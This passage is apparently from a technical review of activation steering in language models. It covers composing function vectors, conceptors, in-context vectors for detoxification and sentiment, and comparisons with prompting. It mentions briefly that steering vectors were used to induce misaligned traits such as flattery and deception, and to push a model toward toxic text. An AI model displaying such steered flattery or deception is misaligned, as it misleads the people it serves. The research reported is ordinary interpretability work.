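The summed vector gives higher accuracy than ten examples on the first three tasks. On country–capital, its accuracy is nearly twice as high, so GPT-J can find the last country and name its capital but often fails when it has to infer the task from examples.

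The summed vector does badly on present–past, plurals, antonyms and French. On the first three, the vector extracted directly from the compound task does no better, so addition isn't the main problem there. GPT-J's ordinary present–past vector was already weak, restoring only 19.7% of the model's few-shot ability on single verbs. French is the only task where adding vectors did worse than extracting one.

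The country–capital result is also evidence against an exact parallelogram. If the interaction term were zero, the summed and extracted vectors would be identical and would score the same, apart from sampling noise. The summed vector scores 60% and the extracted vector 15%, so the term must be large enough to affect the score, and leaving it out helps. Perhaps the compound prompts add something to the extracted vector that hurts performance on a bare list.

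Todd and colleagues repeated the test in two Llama 2 models:

| Task on the last item | 13B: examples | 13B: extracted | 13B: summed | 70B: examples | 70B: extracted | 70B: summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize first letter | 85% | 89% | 89% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Country–capital | 86% | 73% | 37% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Product–company | 47% | 44% | 60% | 49% | 34% | 34% |
| Capitalize | 94% | 63% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
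| Singular–plural | 89% | 43% | 53% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| Present–past | 96% | 22% | 24% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Antonym | 53% | 26% | 17% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| English–French | 75% | 32% | 12% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

In the 70B model, the summed vector is never worse than the extracted one and beats it by at most 8 points, as we would expect if the interaction term were small. Present–past fails in GPT-J but reaches 94% in the 70B model, so the failure isn't a general limit on composing that task. French stays at 17% or below in all three models.

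On country–capital, the same formula scores 45 points higher than the extracted vector in GPT-J but 36 points lower in the 13B model. Success in one model is therefore a poor guide to success in another, even for the same pair of tasks.

### Are selection and transformation separate?

Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may work because the model uses different mechanisms to select a word and to transform it. One part of the vector could cause the model to locate the right item, while another causes it to transform that item. The results give this some support, since all eight sums use the same change from First-Copy to Last-Copy and several of them work well.

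The explanation doesn't account for the failures, because all eight tasks combine selection with transformation. A weak transformation part could explain some of the failures, but not country–capital in the 13B model, where a single extracted vector can encode the compound task fairly well.

The selection part may also contribute less than it seems. In a bare list, the last item comes right before the answer, so a model that receives a country–capital vector might use the last country by default. One control would add the ordinary country–capital vector, extracted from single-country prompts, to the same lists. If GPT-J also scored about 60% with that vector, the arithmetic would have contributed very little. Building a First-Capital vector from the other three would be a harder test, because the model would have to skip four later countries.

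Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, measured a similar interaction term for prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, give advice". Xu compared a baseline prompt with prompts that changed the persona, the task or both, and computed:

interaction = joint effect − persona effect − task effect

Each effect is a difference between residual streams at the last token. In the small model Gemma-2-2B-IT, the joint effect at layer 14 had a median cosine similarity of 0.874 with the sum of the separate effects. Even at this similarity, the interaction term (the joint effect minus the sum) must be at least √(1 − 0.874²) ≈ 0.49 times as long as the joint effect.

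Xu then replaced the true state with the sum and used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's next ten predictions changed. The sum was a good substitute in early layers but a poor one later, as the median divergence rose from 0.0004 at layer 6 to 0.033 at layer 10 and 1.371 at layer 18.

The early result is weaker than it looks because the persona text was still in the prompt, where later layers could attend to it. In a test with longer persona descriptions, words typical of the persona appeared in 16 of 24 normal outputs, 14 of 24 with the summed state, and 15 of 24 after Xu subtracted the persona effect altogether. This one state evidently has little effect on the persona in the output.

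When Xu removed the persona text, inserting the sum reduced the divergence from the normal output only from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the true state from the full prompt reduced it only to 2.64. Even an exact sum would therefore have left most of the divergence, because the main obstacle was fitting a long persona into one state.

### Addition ignores order

Write f for the first step of a compound task and g for the second, so that the answer is g(f(x)). The order of the steps can change the answer, but the order of addition can't change the vector:

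v(f) + v(g) = v(g) + v(f)

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) includes a task that adds 10 to a number and then doubles it. Starting from 699, this gives 709 and then 1418. Doubling first gives 1398 and then 1408. Adding the vectors for "add 10" and "double" produces the same vector in either order, so on the same prompt the model can't give the right answer for both orders.

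A vector for the compound task could still record the order, but only in its interaction term. If v(f then g) = v(f) + v(g) + I(f then g), and likewise for the reverse order, then:

v(f then g) − v(g then f) = I(f then g) − I(g then f)

Plain addition leaves out the interaction term, and with it everything that distinguishes the two orders.

A summed vector can't distinguish "translate, then take the opposite" from the reverse, but this isn't a problem when both orders give the same word, as they usually do. "Clean" becomes "sale" whether the intermediate word is "propre" or "dirty". In other tasks, only one order makes sense. A model asked for the capital of the country that contains a park has to identify the country before it can find the capital.

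Order doesn't matter in the list experiment either. Choosing the last country and then naming its capital gives the same answer as replacing every country with its capital and then choosing the last one. The experiment's successes are therefore not evidence against the order objection.

One possible solution is to add the vectors at different layers, with the vector for the first step earlier in the network. Stolfo and colleagues used different layers for different instructions, but requirements such as length and format don't have to be applied in a particular order. A better test would use the vectors for adding 10 and doubling on an input of 699, then swap their layers to see whether the answer changes from 1418 to 1408.

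### How models handle two steps without added vectors

A summed vector is more likely to work if the model already does the compound task in two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick studied 18 two-step tasks, with ten examples of the compound task in each prompt. They found that a model may do each step correctly on its own but fail when it has to combine them.

They call this the compositionality gap. Llama 3 3B failed the compound task on 20% to 100% of the queries for which it could do every step, depending on the task. Across four representative tasks, the gap fell from 72% in Llama 3 1B to 39% in Llama 3 405B. Models that write out their reasoning had smaller gaps, with 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

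Function vectors usually have to trigger the whole task before the model produces the next token, so the model can't write down an intermediate answer as a reasoning model can. If adding two vectors fails to produce the compound task, the failure may therefore reflect the model's difficulty with combining steps, even if each vector works on its own.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also used the logit lens to look for the first step's result in the model's intermediate states. When Llama 3 3B found an antonym and translated it into Spanish, the English antonym became readable in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When the model was asked for the birth year of a movie's director, the director's name never became readable, although the model answered correctly.

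Whether the intermediate answer was readable explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. The model was more likely to skip the intermediate answer when adding a single fixed offset to the input's representation brought it close to that of the final answer. How well such an offset fitted each task explained 65% of the variation in readability.

The results suggest that antonyms and translation are better candidates for chaining than directors and birth years. If the model goes directly from a movie to its director's birth year, a vector that triggers "name the director" may not contribute to that computation. But the logit lens can miss an answer that the model encodes in another form, so the model may still identify the director first even if the lens doesn't show it.

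*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a different kind of two-step task. Every sum in the examples has an answer that is too large by one, as in "3 + 3 = 7", so the model has to do the addition and then add one to the result. Different attention heads send different parts of the function vector, which together make up the complete function. This shows that added parts can produce a step that depends on an earlier result. But the parts come from examples of the compound task, so they may fit together in a way that vectors from two separate tasks would not.

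### Adding a translation vector to an antonym vector

In *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested chaining more directly in Llama3-8B. They trained a vector for each simple task on ten word pairs instead of extracting it from attention heads. They added an antonym or synonym vector to a translation vector at the same layer and compared the sum with a vector trained on ten examples of the compound task.

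The table shows how often the output exactly matched the listed answer. The last column is the product of the two single-task vectors' scores, a rough estimate of how often two independent steps would both succeed.

| Compound task | Summed vector | Vector trained on the compound task | Product of single-task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then French | 32.4% | 55.1% | 40.9% |
| Antonym, then German | 23.7% | 54.6% | 31.9% |
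| Synonym, then French | 64.4% | 76.8% | 27.7% |
| Synonym, then German | 60.1% | 78.0% | 21.6% |

The antonym results are good evidence of chaining. A blend would produce English antonyms or French translations of the original word, neither of which would match a French antonym. The sums score a little below the products, roughly as expected if both steps happen but sometimes interfere with each other.

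The higher synonym scores are much less convincing. The synonym vector alone gives the listed synonym only 34.9% of the time, so it would be strange if the model could find that synonym and then translate it 64.4% of the time. A likely explanation is that a word and its synonym often have the same translation, so the model could match the listed French word by translating the query and ignoring the synonym step. Testing the translation vector alone on these tasks would settle this, but Nguyen and colleagues compare the sum only with the retrained vector.

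Exact matching also rejects good answers that aren't on the list. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, the summed vector scored 73.1% for French antonyms but only 31.2% for German ones. The German translation vector combines poorly with the antonym vector even though it works well alone. GPT-4 accepted 87.2% of the translations it produced by itself, compared with 76.8% for the French vector.

Yang and colleagues tried to trigger two-step tasks using the heads whose outputs decode to words describing a task. They found these heads separately for each step, then activated both sets together. This recovered 12% to 50% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

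### Conceptors instead of sums

Postmus and Abreu replaced the vector with a matrix called a conceptor. An average vector records only the center of a task's activations, while a conceptor also records the directions in which they are large. In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024), they computed it from the last-token states on n few-shot prompts, stacked as the rows of a matrix X:

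R = XᵀX / n

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, not the interaction term, and α controls how many directions the conceptor keeps. To steer the model, they multiply its state by the conceptor and by a strength β:

h ← β·C·h

The conceptor keeps a fraction λ / (λ + α⁻²) of each main direction of R, where λ measures how large the task's activations are in that direction. With α = 0.1, for example, α⁻² is 100, so the conceptor keeps 90% of a direction with λ = 900, half of one with λ = 100, and about 1% of one with λ = 1.

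On single tasks in GPT-J, conceptors reached 52.1% accuracy for antonyms and 81.6% for country–capital, compared with 20.5% and 32.0% from adding the average of the whole state. Todd and colleagues had already improved on that cruder vector by selecting attention heads. Their function vectors reached 48.2% and 83.2% on the same tasks, though under different scoring rules. The experiment therefore doesn't show that conceptors beat function vectors.

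Conceptors also come with logical operations. NOT keeps whatever the original conceptor removes, and AND keeps mainly the directions that both conceptors keep:

NOT C = I − C

C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

If both conceptors keep 90% of a direction, AND keeps about 82% of it. If one keeps 90% and the other 10%, AND keeps slightly less than 10%, whereas an average would keep 50%.

Postmus and Abreu combined conceptors for three pairs of functions, including antonyms with English-to-French translation. In GPT-J, the AND combination beat the average of the two steering vectors on all three compound tasks. For French antonyms, it also beat an average vector computed from examples of the compound task.

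Addition can probably work better than this comparison suggests. The researchers averaged whole states, which contain a large offset shared by nearly all the model's activations. Subtracting this offset had already raised the country–capital vector's accuracy from 32.0% to 63.9%, but the combined vectors still included it. A comparison with centered vectors, or with sums of selected heads, would be fairer.

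AND doesn't solve the order problem either, because swapping C₁ and C₂ in the formula leaves the result unchanged. If the state were multiplied by one conceptor and then the other, the result would usually depend on which came first, but that order needn't match the order in which the tasks are applied.

It's also not obvious why a compound task should need the directions that both simple tasks share. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that AND is useful mainly when the two sets of directions overlap. They compared two pairs of concepts, political leaning and sentiment, with an overlap of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights, with an overlap of 0.50. For each pair, they gave 300 multiple-choice questions to Gemma-2-2B-IT. Each question had one option that matched both concepts, two that matched only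 one of them and one that was neutral.

AND raised the average probability of the option matching both concepts from 0.26 to 0.32 for the low-overlap pair and from 0.29 to 0.34 for the high-overlap pair. These gains are about the same, so they don't support the claim that AND works better with more overlap. Better evidence for the claim is that the model didn't choose this option more often for the low-overlap pair.

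Combining AND with NOT had a clearer effect. Steering toward abortion and away from LGBTQ rights raised the probability of the abortion-only option from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only option from 0.31 to 0.22. This is useful for separating related subjects, but it is still blending, because neither concept operates on the result of the other.

### Blending tasks

A model can also blend tasks without any intervention, which Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) call task superposition in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. They put 20 examples of each of several tasks into one prompt, in random order. After examples of addition with answers written as numerals and in English, French and Spanish, Llama-3 70B split its probability for the answer to "91 + 83" among the four correct forms, giving one 52% and each of the others between 11% and 22%.

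They then extracted task vectors from such prompts in Llama-3 8B. When a prompt contained examples of two tasks, its vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks, and its position depended on the share of examples for each. They projected the vectors onto two dimensions chosen to separate the tasks, which may hide other differences between the full vectors.

To test whether such mixtures cause the blending, they inserted a weighted average of two task vectors:

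v = λ·v₁ + (1 − λ)·v₂

One task was to copy the first of two numbers, and the other was to copy the second. Changing λ shifted probability from one number to the other, and intermediate values made both likely. The model didn't combine the numbers, for example by adding them. Addition was a separate task with its own vector. Likewise, mixing the vectors for translating into German and Italian made both translations likely.

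The inserted mixtures also gave more probability to irrelevant answers than prompts with mixed examples did, and the probabilities followed λ less closely. Averaging therefore produces some blending but doesn't fully reproduce the effect of mixed examples. Xiong and colleagues also note that the blend rarely appears in the generated text, because once the model has generated the first token of one answer, it usually continues with that task alone.

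Blending works best when the goals are compatible. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a separate vector for each of three common chess tactics (forks, pins and skewers) to help a chess model solve puzzles. Adding all three vectors raised the average improvement in the log-probability of the correct move from 0.403 to 0.804. Each tactic improved at least 1.5 times as much as it did with its own vector alone.

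The tactics probably have a lot in common, so each vector may partly encode a general preference for tactical moves. The combined change is also larger, because the researchers didn't scale the vectors down after adding them. As with Davidson and colleagues' doubled vectors, a fair control would test whether strengthening one vector helps as much as the combination.

Other goals interfere with each other. *ORBIT* (2026) measured angles between vectors for different tones and found a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". Adding two vectors of equal length multiplies the push along each original direction by (1 + cosine). The push toward each tone would therefore be 55% of the intended amount for "concise" plus "expert" and 146% for "casual" plus "empathetic". Unequal lengths make this worse, because the longer vector dominates the sum.

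In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) combine behaviors using input tokens instead of adding vectors. They train one artificial token for each behavior, such as answering in Spanish or using 10 to 50 words, and another token that means "and". They place the "and" token between two behavior tokens after the user's question, and the model combines them through its normal processing. The "and" token also worked with behaviors and numbers of behaviors not seen in its training, and models followed combined requirements better with this method than with added activation vectors.

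Because the tokens form a sequence, the model could in principle use their order. Radevski and colleagues treat any change in accuracy after swapping the tokens as a weakness. That makes sense for language and length, but a token for chaining tasks would have to be trained to make the output depend on order, since adding 10 and then doubling should give a different answer from doubling and then adding 10.

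## Steering toxicity and sentiment with in-context vectors

An insult has many acceptable polite versions, so a list of word pairs can't define politeness the way it defines antonyms. In-context vectors instead use pairs of whole texts, one in the unwanted style and one in the wanted style. Sheng Liu and colleagues introduced them in 2023 and claimed they make in-context learning more effective and easier to control. Two later questions are whether they change style better than function vectors do, and better than a prompt that asks for the style.

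### From paired texts to a direction

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, use the original recipe to make chat models safer and write out each step. With toxic and polite sentences, it works like this:

1. Collect k pairs of texts (x, y), where x is a toxic sentence and y is a polite version of it.
2. Run the model on each text and save the state of the last token after every layer. Join these states into one long vector H. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 4,096 entries each, so H has 131,072 entries.
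3. For each pair, compute the difference d = H(y) − H(x).
4. Find the direction v along which the differences are largest.
5. Cut v back into one piece per layer, and add each piece at its own layer, at every token position of the new prompt and the output.

In symbols, steps 4 and 5 are:

v = the vector u of length 1 that maximizes the mean of (u·d)² over the k pairs

h(ℓ) ← h(ℓ) + α·v(ℓ)

Here v(ℓ) is the part for layer ℓ, and α sets the strength. Hazra and colleagues then rescale the new state to its original length to protect the model's other abilities.

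The recipe uses the last token because only its state can draw on the whole text. A small example illustrates three of the choices in step 4. Suppose the states have only two entries, one for politeness and one for subject matter, and two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The mean squared difference is 9 along the politeness entry and 1 along the other, so v = (1, 0), which excludes the subject matter of the individual sentences. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), who invented the method, explain in a later paper, *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, that they take the main direction to remove this kind of noise from particular examples.

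The formula above skips a step in ordinary principal component analysis, which would first subtract the average difference, (3, 0). That would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), making subject matter the main direction instead of politeness. Because of the square, the formula also gives v and −v the same score, so the user has to check which one points toward politeness.

Hazra and colleagues built their vector from only about 30 harmful questions, each with a harmful and a safe answer. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the vector lowered the share of successful attacks from 19.8% to 14.6% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and from 61.0% to 44.2% in Mistral 7B. These reductions are useful but modest. The full method, which also edits the model's weights, reduces the shares to 6.2% and 24.2%.

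### Word tasks and style tasks in one model

Brumley and colleagues compared in-context vectors with function vectors, mostly in Llama 2-Chat 7B. They took four tasks from Todd and colleagues: antonyms, synonyms, country–capital and capitalizing a word's first letter. They also used two behavioral tasks, detoxification and sentiment transfer. For detoxification, they had GPT-4 write respectful versions of the most toxic sentences in the ParaDetox dataset, which gave 1,057 pairs. For sentiment transfer, GPT-4 shortened 1,000 one-star Yelp reviews to at most 25 words and then wrote a positive version of each.

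On word tasks, an output counted as correct if its first word matched the answer. For the behavior tasks, one classifier checked whether the output was safe and another whether it was positive. The evaluation also included generation entropy, which falls when a text keeps repeating the same two- and three-word sequences.

Function vectors did better on all four word tasks, and in-context vectors did better on both behavior tasks. The table gives scores for three of the six tasks.

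| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize first letter | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Detoxification | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment transfer | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

On sentiment, the function vector pushes the model the wrong way, and fewer outputs are positive than without any vector. On detoxification it is also worse than nothing on average, but with a standard deviation of 33.1 points, so some function vectors may well have helped. (The paper gives the model for the detoxification scores as Llama 2 7B in one place and Pythia 6.9B in another.)

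The behavior scores in this table overstate how well in-context vectors work, because the pair format that produced them steered strongly but badly damaged the text. Generation entropy fell from 3.49 to 2.74 on detoxification and from 3.52 to 2.37 on sentiment, but barely changed on capitalization. For one toxic sentence, the output was just "A:" repeated.

Brumley and colleagues excluded outputs with an entropy below 2.0 from the scores and reported a vector only if at least 60% of its outputs passed this test. A vector that barely qualified would therefore produce a readable and safe output 0.6 × 96.2% ≈ 58% of the time, less than the unsteered model's 67.2%. For sentiment, the same calculation gives 52%, still more than twice the unsteered score. With plain pairs of sentences, the text was much more fluent and the steering somewhat weaker, but in-context vectors still beat function vectors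 on both tasks.

The classifiers also don't measure whether an output keeps the meaning of the original. A complaint about a car rental company with "clueless staff" became "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!" This counts as successful sentiment transfer under the researchers' definition, but it isn't a faithful rewrite.

In-context vectors were also tuned more than function vectors. Brumley and colleagues tried many strengths and numbers of examples for in-context vectors and kept the best for each task. They used one strength and one layer for function vectors, because varying the strength produced incoherent text. This difference makes function vectors' better results on word tasks more convincing and their worse results on behavior tasks a little less convincing.

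### Why function vectors do badly on style

A function vector can only work for a task if a few attention heads have a large causal effect on that task. Brumley and colleagues summed the average effects of the top 20 heads for each task. The total was high for country–capital, where function vectors work well, and low for detoxification, where they don't. Across tasks, the total correlated strongly with the function vector's accuracy. They conclude that a small set of heads doesn't control broad behaviors, and that attention alone may not either.

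This explanation is plausible, but the result may be partly due to the measure, which counts only the correct answer's probability. That works when the answer is "Cairo", but a polite rewrite can begin with almost any word, so a head could make the output much more polite without making the listed rewrite more likely. A fairer test would rank heads by their effect on the classifier's output. The correlation is also based on only six tasks.

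The choice of layer accounts for some of the failure. Adding function vectors at the middle layer instead of the usual layer 11 improved average performance on the behavior tasks by 10.36%, and using the two middle layers improved it by up to 21.36%. So the vectors contain some information about style, but politeness needs a different layer from antonyms. The larger gain would still raise sentiment transfer only from about 15% to 37%, even if it is measured in percentage points.

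The same changes always made word tasks worse, and adding a function vector at more than two layers made fluency start to collapse. In-context vectors, by contrast, steered less well whenever they were added at fewer layers. This may be because each layer's part of an in-context vector comes from that layer's own states, whereas repeating one function vector at several layers adds it to layers it wasn't made for.

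### How much depends on the examples

Two sentiment in-context vectors built from the same number of text pairs and added at the same strength could have very different effects, depending on which pairs were used. The layout of the pairs also matters. With a capitalization vector built from plain pairs, as in the original method, the model's accuracy was 25.9%, slightly below the 28.8% it reaches without the vector. Brumley and colleagues then put each pair into a question-and-answer layout, with a few random words as the wrong answer and the capitalized word as the right one. Accuracy rose to 66.5%, with no serious loss of fluency.

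This second layout makes sense for a word task because the two texts differ in whether the answer fits the question, and the vector can capture that relation. But the same layout ruined the text on the behavior tasks. No single way of writing the pairs seems to work well for every task, so anyone using an in-context vector for a new purpose will have to experiment.

In-context vectors are also sensitive to changes in the prompt. In Todd and colleagues' sentence templates, where function vectors remained useful, in-context vectors kept their effect on some word tasks and lost nearly all of it on others. Brumley and colleagues think these vectors overfit to the form of the examples. Their tests in natural text covered only word tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether a politeness vector in a chatbot would still work with a different kind of prompt.

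### Compared with a prompt

These results don't show that a vector works better than an instruction, because Brumley and colleagues didn't compare the vectors with a prompt like "rewrite this politely", which a user would normally write. Their prompts contained only the toxic sentence or bad review. The original method also appended the word "Paraphrase:" to the input, but they sensibly removed it to isolate the vector's effect.

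Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, directly compared several methods on ParaDetox with Llama 2 7B and included worked examples. They scored the outputs for toxicity and for ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text.

| Method | Toxicity (lower is better) | ROUGE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.60 | 73.15 |
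| Examples in the prompt | 66.81 | 74.19 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 49.94 | 57.32 |
| In-context vector | 39.54 | 65.97 |
| Subtracting the average toxic state | 37.66 | 61.27 |

The in-context vector removes far more toxicity than the examples do, but it lowers ROUGE by about eight points. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a model can't detoxify a sentence without changing words. The examples are a weak baseline, because they lower toxicity by less than five points in a small model from 2023. A current model with a clear instruction would be a much stronger baseline.

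The last row shows Chytas and Singh's own method, which averages the states of toxic sentences at layer 16 and subtracts the result from every token's state. It uses only one layer and needs no polite versions of the sentences, yet it reaches slightly lower toxicity than the in-context vector. The in-context vector scores better on keeping the rest of the sentence, so the pairs and the 32 layers may matter more for that than for removing toxicity.

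Steering has done much worse than written instructions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The model had to answer ordinary requests while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example in which the model is instructed to refer to programming constructs and data structures, and the user asks how to make a cake.

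A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (c), for answering the request (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three is zero, the score is zero. The table shows results at the earlier of the two layers in each model and the average over all four layers.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
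|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Main direction of differences (LAT) | 0.117 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Main direction of concept texts (PCA) | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.105 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, which a response gets by earning one point on each of the three criteria. If Wu and colleagues averaged over single responses, a mean of 0.239 implies that at least 76% of the responses steered with a difference in means scored zero on at least one criterion. At least 45% of the prompted responses must have scored above zero on all three. Only a trained vector scored close to prompting, and only in the smaller model.

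AxBench doesn't test in-context vectors, and its setup disadvantages the most similar methods it does test. LAT, like the in-context vector method, takes the main direction among differences between paired texts, but it pairs them at random, so about half of the pairs compare two texts of the same kind. For the difference-in-means method, GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, usually in answer to different requests. The resulting vector therefore also includes differences in the two models' writing styles and in topic. Matched pairs would remove much of this. Many of AxBench's concepts also concern particular words, while Brumley and colleagues' results suggest that in-context vectors work better for broad styles.

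Wu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many separate features, scored poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later chose and labeled the features more carefully and came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark, which shows how much such details matter. But LoRA scored below prompting in both Gemma models, so this result doesn't show that the features outperform a prompt.

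### Sentiment and toxicity in summaries

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) comes closer to a practical use of steering by controlling the sentiment, toxicity, reading level and topic of summaries in 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The vectors for sentiment, toxicity and reading level were each an average difference over 100 matched pairs of texts, so they resemble in-context vectors more than the AxBench vectors do. The prompts compared with steering added a phrase to the summary request, such as "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints".

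In the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters), news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. The positive prompt raised this to 0.27, while the vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, the prompt and the vector had about equally strong effects. Both improved with model size, but prompting improved more, probably because larger models follow instructions better.

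Toxicity was harder to steer than sentiment. The original summaries were never toxic, so Braun and colleagues couldn't test whether a vector would reduce toxicity and tried to increase it instead. Even at strength 2, the smallest Llama model's toxicity score reached only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 8B did produce toxic text at about the same strength, but mostly by repeating toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training. A vector's success on sentiment therefore doesn't carry over to a behavior that developers have trained the model to avoid.

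There is still little evidence that steering detoxifies a model better than a good instruction does. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports that its method cut toxicity up to 8.2-fold in Gemma2-2B and 8.1-fold in Llama3-8B, much more than the in-context vector achieved on ParaDetox. But the paper compares its method with other steering methods, so we don't know how much less toxic the same models would be if someone asked them to be polite.

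Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering to prompts such as "You are [description]" for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 100 how well the answers showed each behavior.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate or a vegan activist | 67.1 | 88.7 |
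| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering works about as well as prompting for traits but much worse for imitating specific people. Bas and Novak argue that a vector can change how a model talks but can't supply the facts that make an answer sound like Marie Curie. That fits the pattern so far. However, they used a single layer for everything, and a different layer might have worked better for imitating people.

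### What strength costs, and when a vector is worth it

Steering and prompting nearly tied on personality traits, but steering produced much less coherent and relevant answers. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting, and average relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with about 80. The steering averages may include strengths that nobody would choose in practice. As the strength increased, coherence and relevance fell steadily, while the trait became stronger, peaked and then faded.

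Braun and colleagues show most clearly where the damage begins. They used GPT-5 mini to rate 250 summaries on a scale from 0 to 1 at each strength of a vector that simplifies the language.

| Strength | Faithful to the article | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The vector barely reduces fluency up to strength 1, but by strength 2 more than half of the fluency is gone. These numbers don't apply directly to other vectors. Sentiment steering damaged fluency at higher strengths than this, and toxicity steering was worse. Still, the sentiment score of 0.79 came at strength 2, where a user should expect some loss of fluency.

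Invented facts tend to appear before repetition does. One article in the study was about Finnair, which had to backtrack after denying that it flew over Ukraine. In the small Llama model's unsteered summary, people criticized the airline on social media. In the summary steered toward positive sentiment at strength 1.5, Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". This error is harder to catch than repetition because the text reads well. Prompts had a negligible effect on summary quality.

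The in-context recipe may be especially prone to repetition at high strength because it acts on every token at every layer. With Hazra and colleagues' rescaling, a very large α turns each state almost entirely toward v(ℓ) regardless of the text, so the model loses the differences between positions. A related problem occurs in models that process images. Adding Liu and colleagues' fixed vectors at all layers made these models less likely to describe objects that aren't in the picture, but *Revis* (2026) found that the same vectors also weakened general reasoning. It also found that performance dropped quickly once the strength of such steering passed 0.5, while Liu and colleagues had searched strengths up to 1.0.

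One advantage of a vector over a prompt is that it takes up no room in the context. A vector made from twenty 25-word reviews, each with a rewrite of the same length, saves about 1,000 words per request compared with putting those examples in the prompt. A short instruction also takes up very little room, so this matters mainly for styles that are easier to show than to describe.

The other advantage is that a developer can set the strength numerically, to 0.3 or 0.7 for example, or make it negative to get the opposite style. It's hard to control the degree of a style this precisely by rewording a prompt. But developers have to tune the strength separately for each task, since Brumley and colleagues saw no single value that steered well on every task without harming the text. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell a model only through an online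 service don't usually give.

For sentiment and other broad styles, combining a prompt with a vector often works best. In Gemma 12B, a prompt plus a vector at strength 0.5 moved the average sentiment of summaries by about 0.5 in either direction, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. The combination therefore works at strengths where steering does little harm, but above strength 1 it can damage the text more than the vector alone does.

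Braun and colleagues also tried skipping the vector addition at any token whose state was already further in the desired direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the steering. In Gemma 4B, the sentiment shift on news summaries shrank by 0.12 points.

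## Two-way mappings that a single vector cannot carry

A developer can turn a positive sentiment vector into a negative one by reversing its sign. That doesn't help with a task that runs in both directions at once, where each input determines which direction applies. Dong and colleagues built tasks like this by merging a simple task with its inverse. One of them swaps the case of a letter:

> a → A, B → b, c → C, D →

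The answer for "D" is "d". Dong and colleagues call this a bijection task because it maps the combined set of inputs and outputs onto itself, with one correct answer for each item. The model can determine the direction from the letter. In the mixed prompts that Xiong and colleagues studied, by contrast, a query such as "91 + 83" had several acceptable answers.

### Each direction works alone, but not both together

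Dong and colleagues extracted task vectors from prompts with ten examples and inserted them into bare queries, much as Hendel and colleagues did. The table shows accuracy in Llama-7B. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the direction named in the first column and the second is for the reverse.

| Task | Prompt, one way | Vector, one way | Prompt, two-way | Vector, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
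| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% / 100% | 91% / 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% / 82% | 84% / 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Present to "-ing" form | 99% / 100% | 95% / 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Present to past | 98% / 99% | 91% / 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

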